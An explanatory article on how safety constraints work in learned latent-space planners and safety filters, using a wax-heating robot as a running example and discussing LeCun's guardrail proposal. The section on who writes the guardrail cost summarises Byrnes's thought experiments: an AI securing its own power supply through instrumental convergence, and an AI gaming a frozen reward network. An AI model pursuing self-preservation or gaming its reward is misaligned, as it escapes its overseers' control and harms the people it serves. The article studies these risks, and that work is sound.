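# Safety constraints in learned planners and latent-space guardrails: what they guarantee and where they fail

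## Learned planners, latent states and what a safety guarantee must cover

A learned planner is an AI system that chooses its actions by search. It uses a model learned from recorded data to predict where different sequences of actions lead, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted result scores best. Engineers can add safety terms to the search, so that plans with dangerous predicted outcomes score badly or are excluded, or they can add a separate check after the search that lets an action through or replaces it. Either way, the safety judgement usually depends on a latent, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from the camera image or other input. A check that reads this vector is called a latent-space guardrail. Most of the research concerns robots, but related work applies such guardrails to language models.

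Learned planners combine two older fields, control theory and reinforcement learning. Control theory starts from a given model of a machine and derives guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, adapts more easily to new settings but usually gives up formal guarantees (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) proposes learned planners with fixed guardrail terms in the objective as the basis for future AI systems generally. A proof or test about a planner's latent states covers only vectors inside a computer, so it does not by itself rule out harm in the outside world.

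### From the camera image to the next action

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a cooking robot as its example. This section uses a simplified version, in which a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must melt the wax without ever heating it above 72 °C.

At each time step t a camera delivers an image, the observation o(t). A neural network, the encoder E, turns the image into the latent z(t) = E(o(t)). Many encoders take in a short history of images and actions, because a single frame shows where the pan is but not how fast it is moving. A further network, the predictor f, estimates the latent that would follow if the robot took action a(t):

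ẑ(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))

The hat marks a prediction. Feeding each prediction back into f produces an imagined sequence of latents, ẑ(t+1) to ẑ(t+H), where H is the planning horizon. The encoder and predictor together form the world model.

This imagined run contains only latents, not temperatures, so the planner has to compute every score from latents. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a person supplies a picture of the goal, which for the pan would show melted wax. The encoder turns the picture into a latent z_goal, and the task cost is the squared distance between z_goal and the last predicted latent.

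That cost looks only at the end of the run. A plan that overheats the wax halfway through and lets it cool again could score very well. The guardrail cost closes this gap by applying to every predicted latent along the way. It rests on a constraint classifier ℓ, which engineers train on latents labelled safe or unsafe. In the convention that Kim and colleagues use, ℓ(z) is positive for safe latents and negative for unsafe ones, so a simple guardrail cost is g(z) = max(0, −ℓ(z)): zero where the classifier output is safe, and rising with the size of the violation. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

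‖ẑ(t+H) − z_goal‖² + λ · [g(ẑ(t+1)) + … + g(ẑ(t+H))]

where the weight λ fixes how much progress on the task it takes to outweigh one unit of predicted danger.

Finding the minimum exactly is rarely possible. Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, and keeps the best few. It then draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those few, and repeats. The result is the best plan found, but a better or safer one may exist.

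### Planning a short way ahead, again and again

In model predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first action of its plan, observes the new state and plans again, as *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes. It replans because prediction errors accumulate. Each predicted latent is the input for the next, so a small error at the start can become a large one by the end. A longer horizon lets the planner account for later consequences but exposes it to more of this error. Maes and colleagues therefore execute only the first few planned actions before replanning from a new image.

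Replanning corrects only errors that are visible in the new observation, such as drift in the arm's position. If the wax is hotter than predicted but looks the same in the next image, the next plan starts from the same wrong temperature.

A planner with a short horizon can also miss violations that occur beyond it. Suppose the wax is at 71 °C and the pan has stored so much heat that no action can keep the wax from eventually exceeding its 72 °C limit. The wax may still stay within the limit for all H predicted steps. Control theorists therefore distinguish two kinds of sets. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the constraint set contains every state that is acceptable in itself, which here means every state with the wax at or below 72 °C. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system can stay in if the right actions are chosen.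 The state with the wax at 71 °C and the heat stored in the pan is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

A certificate is a function h that is non-negative inside such a safe set and negative outside it. It allows safety to be established by checking individual states rather than all possible future trajectories. When h is smooth, the system can be kept in the set if, at every point on the set's boundary, some available action keeps h from falling. A planner can get a similar effect by requiring its last predicted state to lie in a terminal set, a region where a known simple controller keeps the system safe from then on. For the pan, the terminal set might be all states in which the pan is clear of the hotplate and cooling.

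### A constraint inside the planner and a filter after it

The guardrail cost above is a soft constraint, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a violation. A hard constraint excludes every plan with an unsafe predicted latent, whatever its task value. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, and notes that they require an accurate model, an optimisation problem that has a solution, and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour.

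A safety filter checks actions chosen by another component, such as a planner, a policy that imitates human demonstrations, or a person at the controls. Wang and colleagues' tutorial on certificates divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback, while others make the smallest sufficient correction. The predictive safety filter in Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) is of the second kind. It solves a planning problem much like the one in MPC, but its objective is to stay as close as possible to the proposed action while ensuring that a safe plan can continue from there into a terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that this is generally easier than finding a controller that is both safe and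 good at the task, since the filter does not have to do the task well.

For the pan, the backup policy, or fallback, is to lift. How much protection that gives depends on where lifting still works. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) define a policy's recoverable set as the states from which it reaches a safe resting region in a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way. They also point out that a filter that judges actions by whether a backup manoeuvre would succeed may intervene even when the proposed course would have remained safe.

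A filter that works on latents needs an encoder, a classifier and usually a predictor. If it shares these networks with the planner, an error in the encoder affects both, and the filter gives little protection against that error.

### Four strengths of claim

"The robot is safe" can mean several things, and the differences between them matter more than the choice between a planner and a filter. The table lists the four strengths of claim that recur in the literature, where c is a measured violation (zero or below when the state is acceptable) and δ is a small probability.

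| Claim | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | c ≤ 0 at every step, for every disturbance in a stated set | The wax never passes 72 °C, whatever the hotplate does below 500 watts. |
| Probability | The chance of any violation during a run is at most δ | In at least 99% of heatings the wax never passes 72 °C. |
| Average cost | The expected total cost of a run is at most a budget d | The wax spends on average no more than one second per heating above 72 °C. |
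| Measured success | A count of failures in n test runs | The wax overheated in none of 100 test heatings. |

Even the worst-case claim covers only the disturbances in the stated set. The set in the table does not include a 600-watt hotplate.

A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each time step separately or to all steps together. Brunke and colleagues define theirs for each step, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger require all constraints to hold jointly at all times with a given probability. If steps are independent, a robot that is safe at each step with probability 99.9% has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, also gives a probabilistic guarantee, averaged over new examples of the same kind.

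An average-cost budget can allow rare but severe failures. A budget of one second of overheating per heating permits 99 perfect heatings and one in which the wax overheats for 100 seconds. If the cost counts unsafe steps, however, keeping the expected count at or below δ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ, because every bad run contributes at least one. Bounding that probability by δ does not keep the expected count below δ, since a rare bad run can contain hundreds of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a well-chosen cost constraint can imply a probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it.

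Test results require the fewest assumptions about how the system works, but the most about where it will run. After 100 heatings without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), assuming later heatings resemble the tested ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them, those miles may no longer be good evidence that the car is safe.

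### Four conditions for a guarantee about the real pan

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests, and describe what a formal guarantee consists of: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The words "relative to the model" carry a lot of weight in a latent planner, where the model and usually the specification are both learned networks. For the proof to hold for the real pan, four conditions have to be met:

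1. The solver returns a plan that meets the constraint in the model.
2. The model predicts the world well enough.
3. The constraint function marks the right outcomes as unsafe.
4. The latent keeps safe and unsafe states apart.

Each of the four can fail while the other three hold. The overall safety claim is no stronger than the weakest of them, so if one is supported only by a test result, the overall claim is too. If the four fail in at most 1%, 2%, 1% and 3% of runs, then without knowing more, one can promise only that all four hold in at least 93% of runs.

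The solver can return an unsafe plan even when the latent records the wax temperature, the predictor is exact and the classifier is correct. Suppose the search draws 300 action sequences and, by chance, none of them lifts the pan in time. If the constraint is soft, the planner returns the best of the 300, even though the model predicts that it will exceed the limit. A perfect search can also return such a plan if the penalty weight λ is too small. If the constraint is hard, the search may return nothing, and the designer has to decide what happens then. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, if the problem has a solution at one step but none at the next, the filter continues with the safe backup plan it found earlier. A later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), adds a softened version of the problem that always has a solution and steers the system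 back towards states where the original problem has one.

**The model.** Even if the robot has an infrared camera, so that the latent certainly includes the temperature, and the search is exhaustive, the model can still be wrong. Suppose its training data came from thin pans, which stop heating the wax almost as soon as they leave the hotplate, and the robot picks up a heavy one. The model predicts that lifting the pan at 71.5 °C is safe, but the heavy pan keeps heating the wax past the limit. Search makes such errors more likely to matter, because an optimiser can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*.

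How accurate the model must be depends on the safety margin. If the predicted temperature is never more than 2 °C too low, a planner that keeps the prediction below 70 °C keeps the wax below 72 °C. Tube-based MPC likewise tightens its constraints by the largest deviation that the allowed disturbances can cause. Where no such bound exists, the guarantee may have to be probabilistic. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proven safe in the model over n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, this lower bound is only about 37%.

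A plan can satisfy the constraint function and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Kim and colleagues label a heating as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image passes a threshold that corresponds to an average of 72 °C. That label is sensible, but the average can stay below the limit while one patch scorches. Even if the classifier reproduced the label perfectly, the latent state recorded every hot spot and the predictor correctly predicted each one, the planner would still accept a plan that burns the wax at the edge. Constraints are harder to write down when the harm is vaguer than a temperature limit. Dalrymple and colleagues take as their hard case a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about the borderline cases.

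Without an infrared camera, wax at 68 °C and wax at 76 °C may look the same to an ordinary colour camera. If the encoder then maps both states to one latent z, the classifier must give both the same value ℓ(z), so it either misses the overheated wax (if the value is positive) or wrongly flags the safe wax as unsafe (if it is negative). More labels or a larger classifier cannot help, because z does not contain the difference between the two states. The set of all real states that share one latent is called a fiber, and this problem arises wherever a fiber contains both safe and unsafe states.

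This failure is hard to notice from inside the system. The predictor may forecast every latent exactly while the temperature climbs, so low prediction error is no evidence against the failure. Success at the task doesn't rule it out either, because a latent can hold enough information to melt the wax but not enough to melt it safely. A learned latent may not represent the temperature at all. In classical control, by contrast, an engineer lists the state variables by hand, and a temperature that no sensor measures still appears in the list as an uncertain quantity, which Kim and colleagues call a known unknown.

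The latent must also distinguish between states that are safe now but could lead to different outcomes, as well as separating currently safe states from unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues give the example of an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. A colour camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but before the robot tilts the bottle, the full one and the empty one look alike. Both are safe at that point, although only the full one can spill.

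## Safety terms inside the planning objective

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, claims that a system that plans under guardrail costs is safe by construction. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed the design, and his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* described it at length the same year. A few small calculations show when the claim holds and when it fails.

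### LeCun's proposal

LeCun divides an AI system into six modules. The perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts the results of an action, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. The cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun calls the agent's discomfort. The actor searches for actions that keep this number low, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

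The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate problems, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a behavioural rule. Engineers hard-wire it, and training doesn't change it. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost.

In his 2024 lecture, LeCun placed guardrail costs on the entire predicted trajectory and called the procedure identical to model predictive control. When the future is uncertain, the planner can sample several predictions and optimise for the worst of them or for their average. LeCun also arranges planners in a hierarchy, with guardrails at each level. A high level might choose "get to the airport" as a subgoal, and a lower level works out the movements. LeCun's April lecture *World Models* (2026) again places guardrail costs on the predicted states. AMI Labs, the company he co-founded, describes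 its aim as systems that plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". It had recently raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture.

LeCun contrasts this approach with large language models (LLMs). In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in part in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning". That July, in the interview in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he argued that an LLM gets its objective from the prompt and that how it responds depends entirely on its training, whereas a system with his architecture can only pursue its objective within the guardrails.

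This argument has some merit, because engineers can read and test a separate cost function, and the planner applies it to every new plan, including plans unlike any in the training data. Another of his arguments, made against LLMs, also applies to planners. In the 2024 lecture he held that if each word an LLM produces has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for a planner whose world model is wrong with some small probability at each step. In both cases the formula ignores recovery from errors. A planner recovers from some errors by replanning, and an LLM can also go back and correct its answer.

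LeCun's texts also describe two quite different optimisation problems. In 2024 he had the planner minimise the task and guardrail objectives together, which makes the guardrail a penalty. His 2026 wording, "subject to safety guardrails", suggests a hard constraint.

### When a task gain buys a violation

With a penalty, the planner minimises J(a) + λ·G(a), where a is a sequence of actions, J is its task cost, G is its guardrail cost and λ is the weight on G relative to J. Suppose the robot from the previous section has three plans for melting the wax. J measures how far the wax is from fully melted at the end of the plan, and G adds up the degrees by which the predicted temperature exceeds 72 °C.

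| Plan | Task cost J | Guardrail cost G | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High heat | 2 | 3 | **5** | 11 | 20 |
| Medium heat | 7.5 | 0.1 | 7.6 | **7.8** | 8.1 |
| Low heat | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

At λ = 1 the planner chooses high heat, because a task gain of 6 outweighs a penalty of 3. At λ = 3 high heat is too expensive, but medium heat still wins and still breaks the limit. The planner chooses low heat only when λ is above 5, which is medium heat's task gain of 0.5 divided by its violation of 0.1. In general, no violation pays if

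λ > (J_safe − J(a)) / G(a) for every violating plan a

where J_safe is the lowest task cost of any plan without a violation.

The required λ depends on the task. If an operator doubles the weight on melting, all the task costs double. At λ = 6, medium heat then totals 15.6 and low heat 16, so the planner chooses medium heat and breaks the limit, even though the guardrail term hasn't changed. LeCun's configurator may adjust the cost module for each task, so the same thing could happen in his design. The guardrail term's weight relative to the task cost therefore has to stay high enough for every task the system receives.

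Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if, above some finite λ, minimising the penalised objective gives the same plans as imposing the hard constraint. Whether this is possible depends on the shape of the penalty. Let x be the number of degrees by which the wax exceeds its limit, and suppose that each extra degree lowers the task cost by 2:

- A linear penalty changes the total by −2x + λx. For any λ above 2, the best choice is x = 0, so the penalty is exact.
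- A quadratic penalty changes the total by −2x + λx². The best choice is x = 1/λ, which is 0.1 °C at λ = 10 and 0.01 °C at λ = 100. It never reaches zero, because a quadratic penalty charges almost nothing for a very small violation.

The 2 in this example is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which the best task cost would fall if the limit rose by one degree. For convex problems (those with no local minima apart from the global one) that meet mild regularity conditions, a linear penalty on each constraint is exact once λ exceeds the largest multiplier. Planning through neural networks is not convex, and the similar theorems for that case apply only to comparisons between a plan and others close to it. All these theorems assume that some plan satisfies the constraint.

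A flat penalty avoids multipliers altogether. If the task cost always lies between 0 and M, and the guardrail assigns a penalty of 1 to any violation, however small, then any weight λ above M gives every violating plan a higher total cost than every safe one. But a flat penalty gives a gradient-based solver no direction in which to improve. Many learned classifiers instead have an output that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They add only a small penalty for a borderline violation and at most λ per step for a catastrophic one, so a large enough task gain can outweigh either penalty.

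### What a feasible plan proves

A hard constraint removes λ. The planner minimises the task cost subject to

ℓ(ẑ(t+k)) ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, H

where ℓ is the constraint classifier and the ẑ are the predicted latents. A plan that meets all H conditions is called feasible, and no task gain can buy its way past them. This is the version that fits LeCun's claim best.

In a feasible plan, the classifier rates each of the H predicted latents as safe. This establishes the first of the previous section's four conditions, but not the other three, which concern the model, the constraint function and the latent. The H constraints also don't cover what happens between predicted steps. An arm moving at one metre per second, with a prediction every 0.2 seconds, travels 20 centimetres between predicted positions, so a cup 8 centimetres wide can stand between them without affecting any of the constraints.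 Engineers can shorten the steps or widen the safety margin to cover the gap.

A search may return no feasible plan because the danger is real and unavoidable, because an error in the model or the classifier makes a safe action look unsafe, or because the solver missed a feasible plan. These cases call for different responses, but the search gives the same result in all three. The system still has to do something, because stopping can also be unsafe, as when a robot arm stops and leaves the pan on the hotplate. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that a system with hard-wired objectives "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". This can be true only in states where at least one acceptable output exists.

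### Danger beyond the last predicted step

A planner can also follow a series of feasible plans into a state from which no feasible plan exists. Suppose the wax warms by a whole number of degrees at each step, and the robot can move the pan to change this rise by at most one degree from one step to the next. The planner looks two steps ahead and heats as fast as the 72 °C limit allows. The wax is at 60 °C and rose by 3 degrees in the last step.

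1. The first plan has rises of 4 and 5 degrees and ends at 69 °C. The robot carries out the first rise, which takes the wax to 64 °C.
2. The second plan has rises of 4 and 4 and ends at exactly 72 °C, which the constraint allows. The robot again carries out the first rise, and the wax reaches 68 °C.
3. The smallest possible rises are now 3 and 2, which lead to 73 °C. No feasible plan exists. Even if the robot cools as hard as it can, the wax will reach 68 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 74 °C.

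Both plans met every condition. The mistake was the second rise of 4 degrees, and its consequences lay beyond the second plan's horizon.

Control engineers want the planning problem to be recursively feasible, which means that if it has a solution now, it will still have one after the robot carries out the first action. In this example, a terminal condition ensures this by requiring that the last predicted temperature, plus any further rises the robot could no longer prevent, not exceed 72 °C. With this condition, the same two-step planner heats the wax more slowly, to 64, 67, 69, 71 and then 72 °C, where it can hold it, and it always has a feasible plan. A three-step horizon would also have excluded the bad move here, but the horizon needed depends on how quickly the system can stop, and long predictions are less accurate.

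In the general proof, the current plan is assumed to end in a terminal set that the backup controller never leaves. After the robot takes the first action, removing that action from the plan and adding one action of the backup controller at the end gives a feasible plan for the new problem. If the solver fails to find a plan, the robot can carry out this one instead.

The proof assumes that the first action leads to the state the model predicted. If the actual state may differ, engineers have to tighten the constraints to leave room for the error. In a latent planner, the terminal set is a set of latents, and engineers also have to show that the learned predictor, under the backup action, keeps every latent in the set inside it. Testing a sample of latents does not show this for the rest.

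LeCun's planning diagrams of 2024 and 2026 put guardrail costs on the predicted states and a task cost on the last one, with no terminal condition. In the 2022 design, the critic plays a related role by estimating the intrinsic cost still to come. But because the critic is a trained network, protection against anything beyond the planning horizon then depends on learning, even if engineers hard-wire every guardrail term. "By design, not by fine-tuning" was meant to avoid this kind of dependence.

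### Plans that the solver misses

Everything so far assumed that the solver finds the best plan. In 2024 LeCun listed several methods that could do the search. Some, such as dynamic programming, can search exhaustively if the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions, but ten actions per step over ten steps gives ten billion sequences. The 2022 design, as Meta AI describes it, uses gradients instead. Every module is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the total cost, and adjust the actions gradually.

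Gradient descent can end in a local minimum that violates the constraint. For example, suppose a robot 24 centimetres wide starts with a planned path through a 20-centimetre gap between two shelves, and the guardrail cost is the depth of the worst collision. In the middle of the gap, the robot overlaps each shelf by 2 centimetres. A small shift to either side makes one overlap deeper, so gradient descent stops there. A free path leads around the shelves, but the solver would have to pass through worse plans to reach it. Raising the penalty weight λ does not help, because it makes the slopes on both sides steeper.

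Sampling methods can get past such barriers, but they examine only a finite number of plans. If one random plan in a thousand is safe, a batch of 300 contains no safe plan with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 3,000 plans, that probability falls to about 5%. The cross-entropy method then concentrates later batches around the best plans, which helps only if those plans lie in the direction of a safe one. Some versions return the average of the best plans. If half of these pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average plan hits the obstacle.

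The remedy is to run the exact sequence the robot is about to carry out through the predictor once more before it moves, and evaluate the constraint at every step. If the plan fails, the robot uses its backup plan. This check works for any solver and takes H predictions, compared with the thousands in the search. Without it, the solver may return a plan that violates the guardrails, even though the planning problem included them.

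### Budgets on average cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning does not impose the constraint on each plan at all. It uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, has to collect as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays within a budget d. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, write the constraint as

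E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ·C(s₁, a₁) + γ²·C(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

where C is the cost of taking an action in a state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later costs.

Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode. Without discounting, a policy that collides once in 10% of episodes exactly meets the budget. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total cost, so a policy could have one collision at that step in about 75% of episodes and still meet the budget.

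The best policy under a budget can include deliberate violations. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 but always causes one collision, while a detour earns 6 and causes none. If the budget allows an average of 0.1 collisions per episode, the best policy takes the shortcut in a random 10% of episodes, for an average reward of 6.4. The optimisation has worked correctly, because the budget permits these collisions.

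Researchers usually solve a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty weight λ again, except that the training process adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured cost − d))

with a step size η. If the policy exceeds its budget, violations become more expensive, and if it stays below, they become cheaper. In the example of the two routes, the right price is 4, where both routes are worth 6. Slightly below 4 the policy always takes the shortcut, and slightly above it never does. Such jumps are one reason why training can oscillate around the threshold, a problem for which Latyshev and colleagues cite a remedy that borrows its update rule from industrial controllers.

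### Results with learned world models

Researchers have long compared these methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Robots with different bodies have to reach goals, push objects or press buttons without running into hazards. The developers no longer maintain Safety Gym, but its successor, Safety Gymnasium, contains all the original tasks.

Latyshev and colleagues tested their planner, SPOWL, in Safety Gymnasium. SPOWL plans three steps ahead using a learned world model that predicts latents, rewards and costs. It also has a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier. The baselines included TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety; SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model planner with safety constraints; and PPO-Lagrangian, which has no world model. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode, separated by a slash, after 5 million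 training steps.

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
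| Doggo (legged robot), goal | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

SPOWL cut the cost by more than 90% compared with TD-MPC2 in every one of these tasks. It kept about 90% of the reward or more with the car and in the point robot's level 1 task, but lost about a third with Doggo, half in the level 2 task and 70% in the button task. Its average cost was low but never zero, and these averages reveal little about the worst episode. SafeDreamer reached zero cost in three of the tasks, though partly by achieving very little. The comparison may also put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage, because its best earlier results were on tasks with camera images, whereas all the systems here received numerical sensor readings. PPO-Lagrangian, in the last column, had a cost budget of 2 but ended up at 35.9 and 43.7 in two of the tasks, which shows that a trained policy does not necessarily keep to the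 budget in its training objective.

The same experiments also address the short-horizon problem. Latyshev and colleagues first gave the planner a fixed limit on predicted cost and tried two ways of predicting it. When they counted only the three planned steps, the planner tended to detect violations too late, and only extremely small limits kept it safe, with a considerable loss of reward. They calculate that even a limit of 1 per plan would permit about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, or roughly one every three steps. Adding a learned estimate of all later costs, the role of LeCun's critic, let the planner look further ahead. But the estimate kept changing during training, so no fixed limit worked throughout. Low limits stopped the robot from exploring, and higher ones led to a steep rise in violations.

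SPOWL therefore uses a moving limit. It runs sequences from its trained policy through the world model, averages their predicted reward and cost, and keeps only plans that are at least as good on both. If no plan qualifies, it uses the policy's own sequences. This works well in the tests, but it only limits cost relative to the policy. If the policy's predicted cost is 5, a plan with a predicted cost of 5 can pass. The fallback policy did well in training, but there is no proof that it keeps the robot safe. Latyshev and colleagues also acknowledge that violations occur early in training, before good policies emerge, which would matter on a real robot.

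### Who writes the guardrail cost?

Everything above takes the guardrail function as given. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who works full time on this problem, argues that nobody yet knows how to write one for a highly capable AI. He quotes the suggestions for the intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 paper, which include physical terms such as excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, a drive towards curiosity, and social terms such as enjoying human company and finding people's pain unpleasant.

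The physical terms are the easiest to justify. A thermometer and a fixed limit of 72 °C need no training, but predicted states are latents, so even this guardrail needs a trained network to estimate temperature from them. If engineers freeze that network, its estimates can still be wrong, and if they then keep training the encoder, the same latent may come to represent a different temperature.

Byrnes sees a different danger in drives such as hunger. Staying in operation and controlling resources help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with different goals tend to pursue both, a tendency that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. If the objective penalizes low battery charge and the world model predicts that people might not recharge the machine, plans that secure its own power supply score well. LeCun could delete the hunger term, but Byrnes answers that an AI may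 need curiosity to work at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

Byrnes mainly criticises the social terms. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes acknowledges that he is guessing how LeCun would build them. In his version, people label video frames according to whether the humans nearby are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a combined score, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes suggests that the highest-scoring situation might be people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, endlessly thanking the machine that keeps it running. In another example, the AI edits films of happy people until some odd texture raises the score far above what any real scene would produce. The frozen network and the critic both have to score situations unlike their training data,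 and the planner's search favours the plans that they wrongly score as good.

These are thought experiments. Byrnes sees no strong reason to rule out such failures, but he does not claim that either outcome is certain. How much the failures matter depends on what the system can do. A robot arm with a pan and a hotplate cannot reach most of the states in which a crude guardrail goes badly wrong, but a system that can invent new technology could reach many of them. LeCun's proposal is meant for systems of human-level intelligence.

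LeCun has answered this kind of objection several times. In an early interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that engineers could hard-wire some limits, though he thought Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics impractical. He told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people claim, because it resembles designing laws for people. In the Digital Watch interview of July 2025, he was more cautious, calling the design of guardrails "not a solved problem" but a feasible one. He expects AI to reach the level of a rat or a cat before human level, which would leave time to work on safety, and he compared the eventual risk to that of an airliner blowing up in flight. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is among the world's most regulated industries. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems also need testing and official approval, but that chatbots do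 not, because their risk of major harm is small.

LeCun and Byrnes agree that the problem is open but disagree about when it has to be solved. LeCun expects engineers to solve it along the way, as they did with jet engines. Byrnes compares the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species, in which case he would halt all other work until somebody knew how to make the species care about people or keep it under human control.

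The comparison with aircraft only partly supports LeCun. Decades of refinement made jet engines reliable, which is a reason to expect good guardrails eventually but not to trust the first ones. The comparison with law is weak for a similar reason. Laws work tolerably well because courts interpret them and parliaments amend them when somebody finds a loophole, but LeCun's 2022 paper requires that neither learning nor outside intervention change the intrinsic cost. This protects guardrails from tampering, but it also preserves any flaws in them for as long as the system runs. Engineers can correct a flaw in the next version if they notice it and its effects were not too serious to recover from.

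## Safety filters that check each action in latent space

The two-step planner in the previous section followed plans that met every constraint and still reached a state where no action could keep the wax below 72 °C. To prevent this, a safety filter must intervene while its backup policy can still keep the wax below that limit.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles. The failure set contains every state in which sweets have already spilled. Just after the arm yanks the closed end of the bag upwards, all the sweets may still be inside, but they will fall out whatever the arm does next. The unsafe set contains states like this one as well as the failure set. All other states form the recoverable set, from which the robot can avoid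 failure indefinitely. This set is at least as large as the recoverable set defined in the first section, because it allows any policy the robot could follow, not just one particular backup policy.

People can label visible failures, such as spilled sweets, from photographs. States where failure has become unavoidable are harder to label because they often look harmless. Designers of latent filters therefore train a classifier on visible failures and use the world model to work out which other states lead to them.

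### Reachability filters

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the recoverable set from the failure set and a model of the dynamics. It gives each latent z a value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

where ℓ is the constraint classifier, positive for safe latents, and f is the predictor. V(z) is the lowest classifier output the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible. A negative value means that the system will fail despite its best efforts, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains.

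Suppose the bag has only five states and the arm has two actions, pulling and lowering. The calculation starts with V = ℓ and applies the formula to every state until V stops changing.

| State | Pulling leads to | Lowering leads to | ℓ | V, round 1 | V, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Raised | At rest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raised | Tilting | At rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tilting | Sliding | Sliding | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
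| Sliding | Spilled | Spilled | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Spilled | Spilled | Spilled | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each round carries negative values back one step. After two rounds, the tilting bag has a value of −1, although its classifier output is still positive. If the bag is raised and the operator wants to pull, a filter that checks only ℓ allows the pull because it counts the tilting bag as safe, while a filter that checks V lowers the bag.

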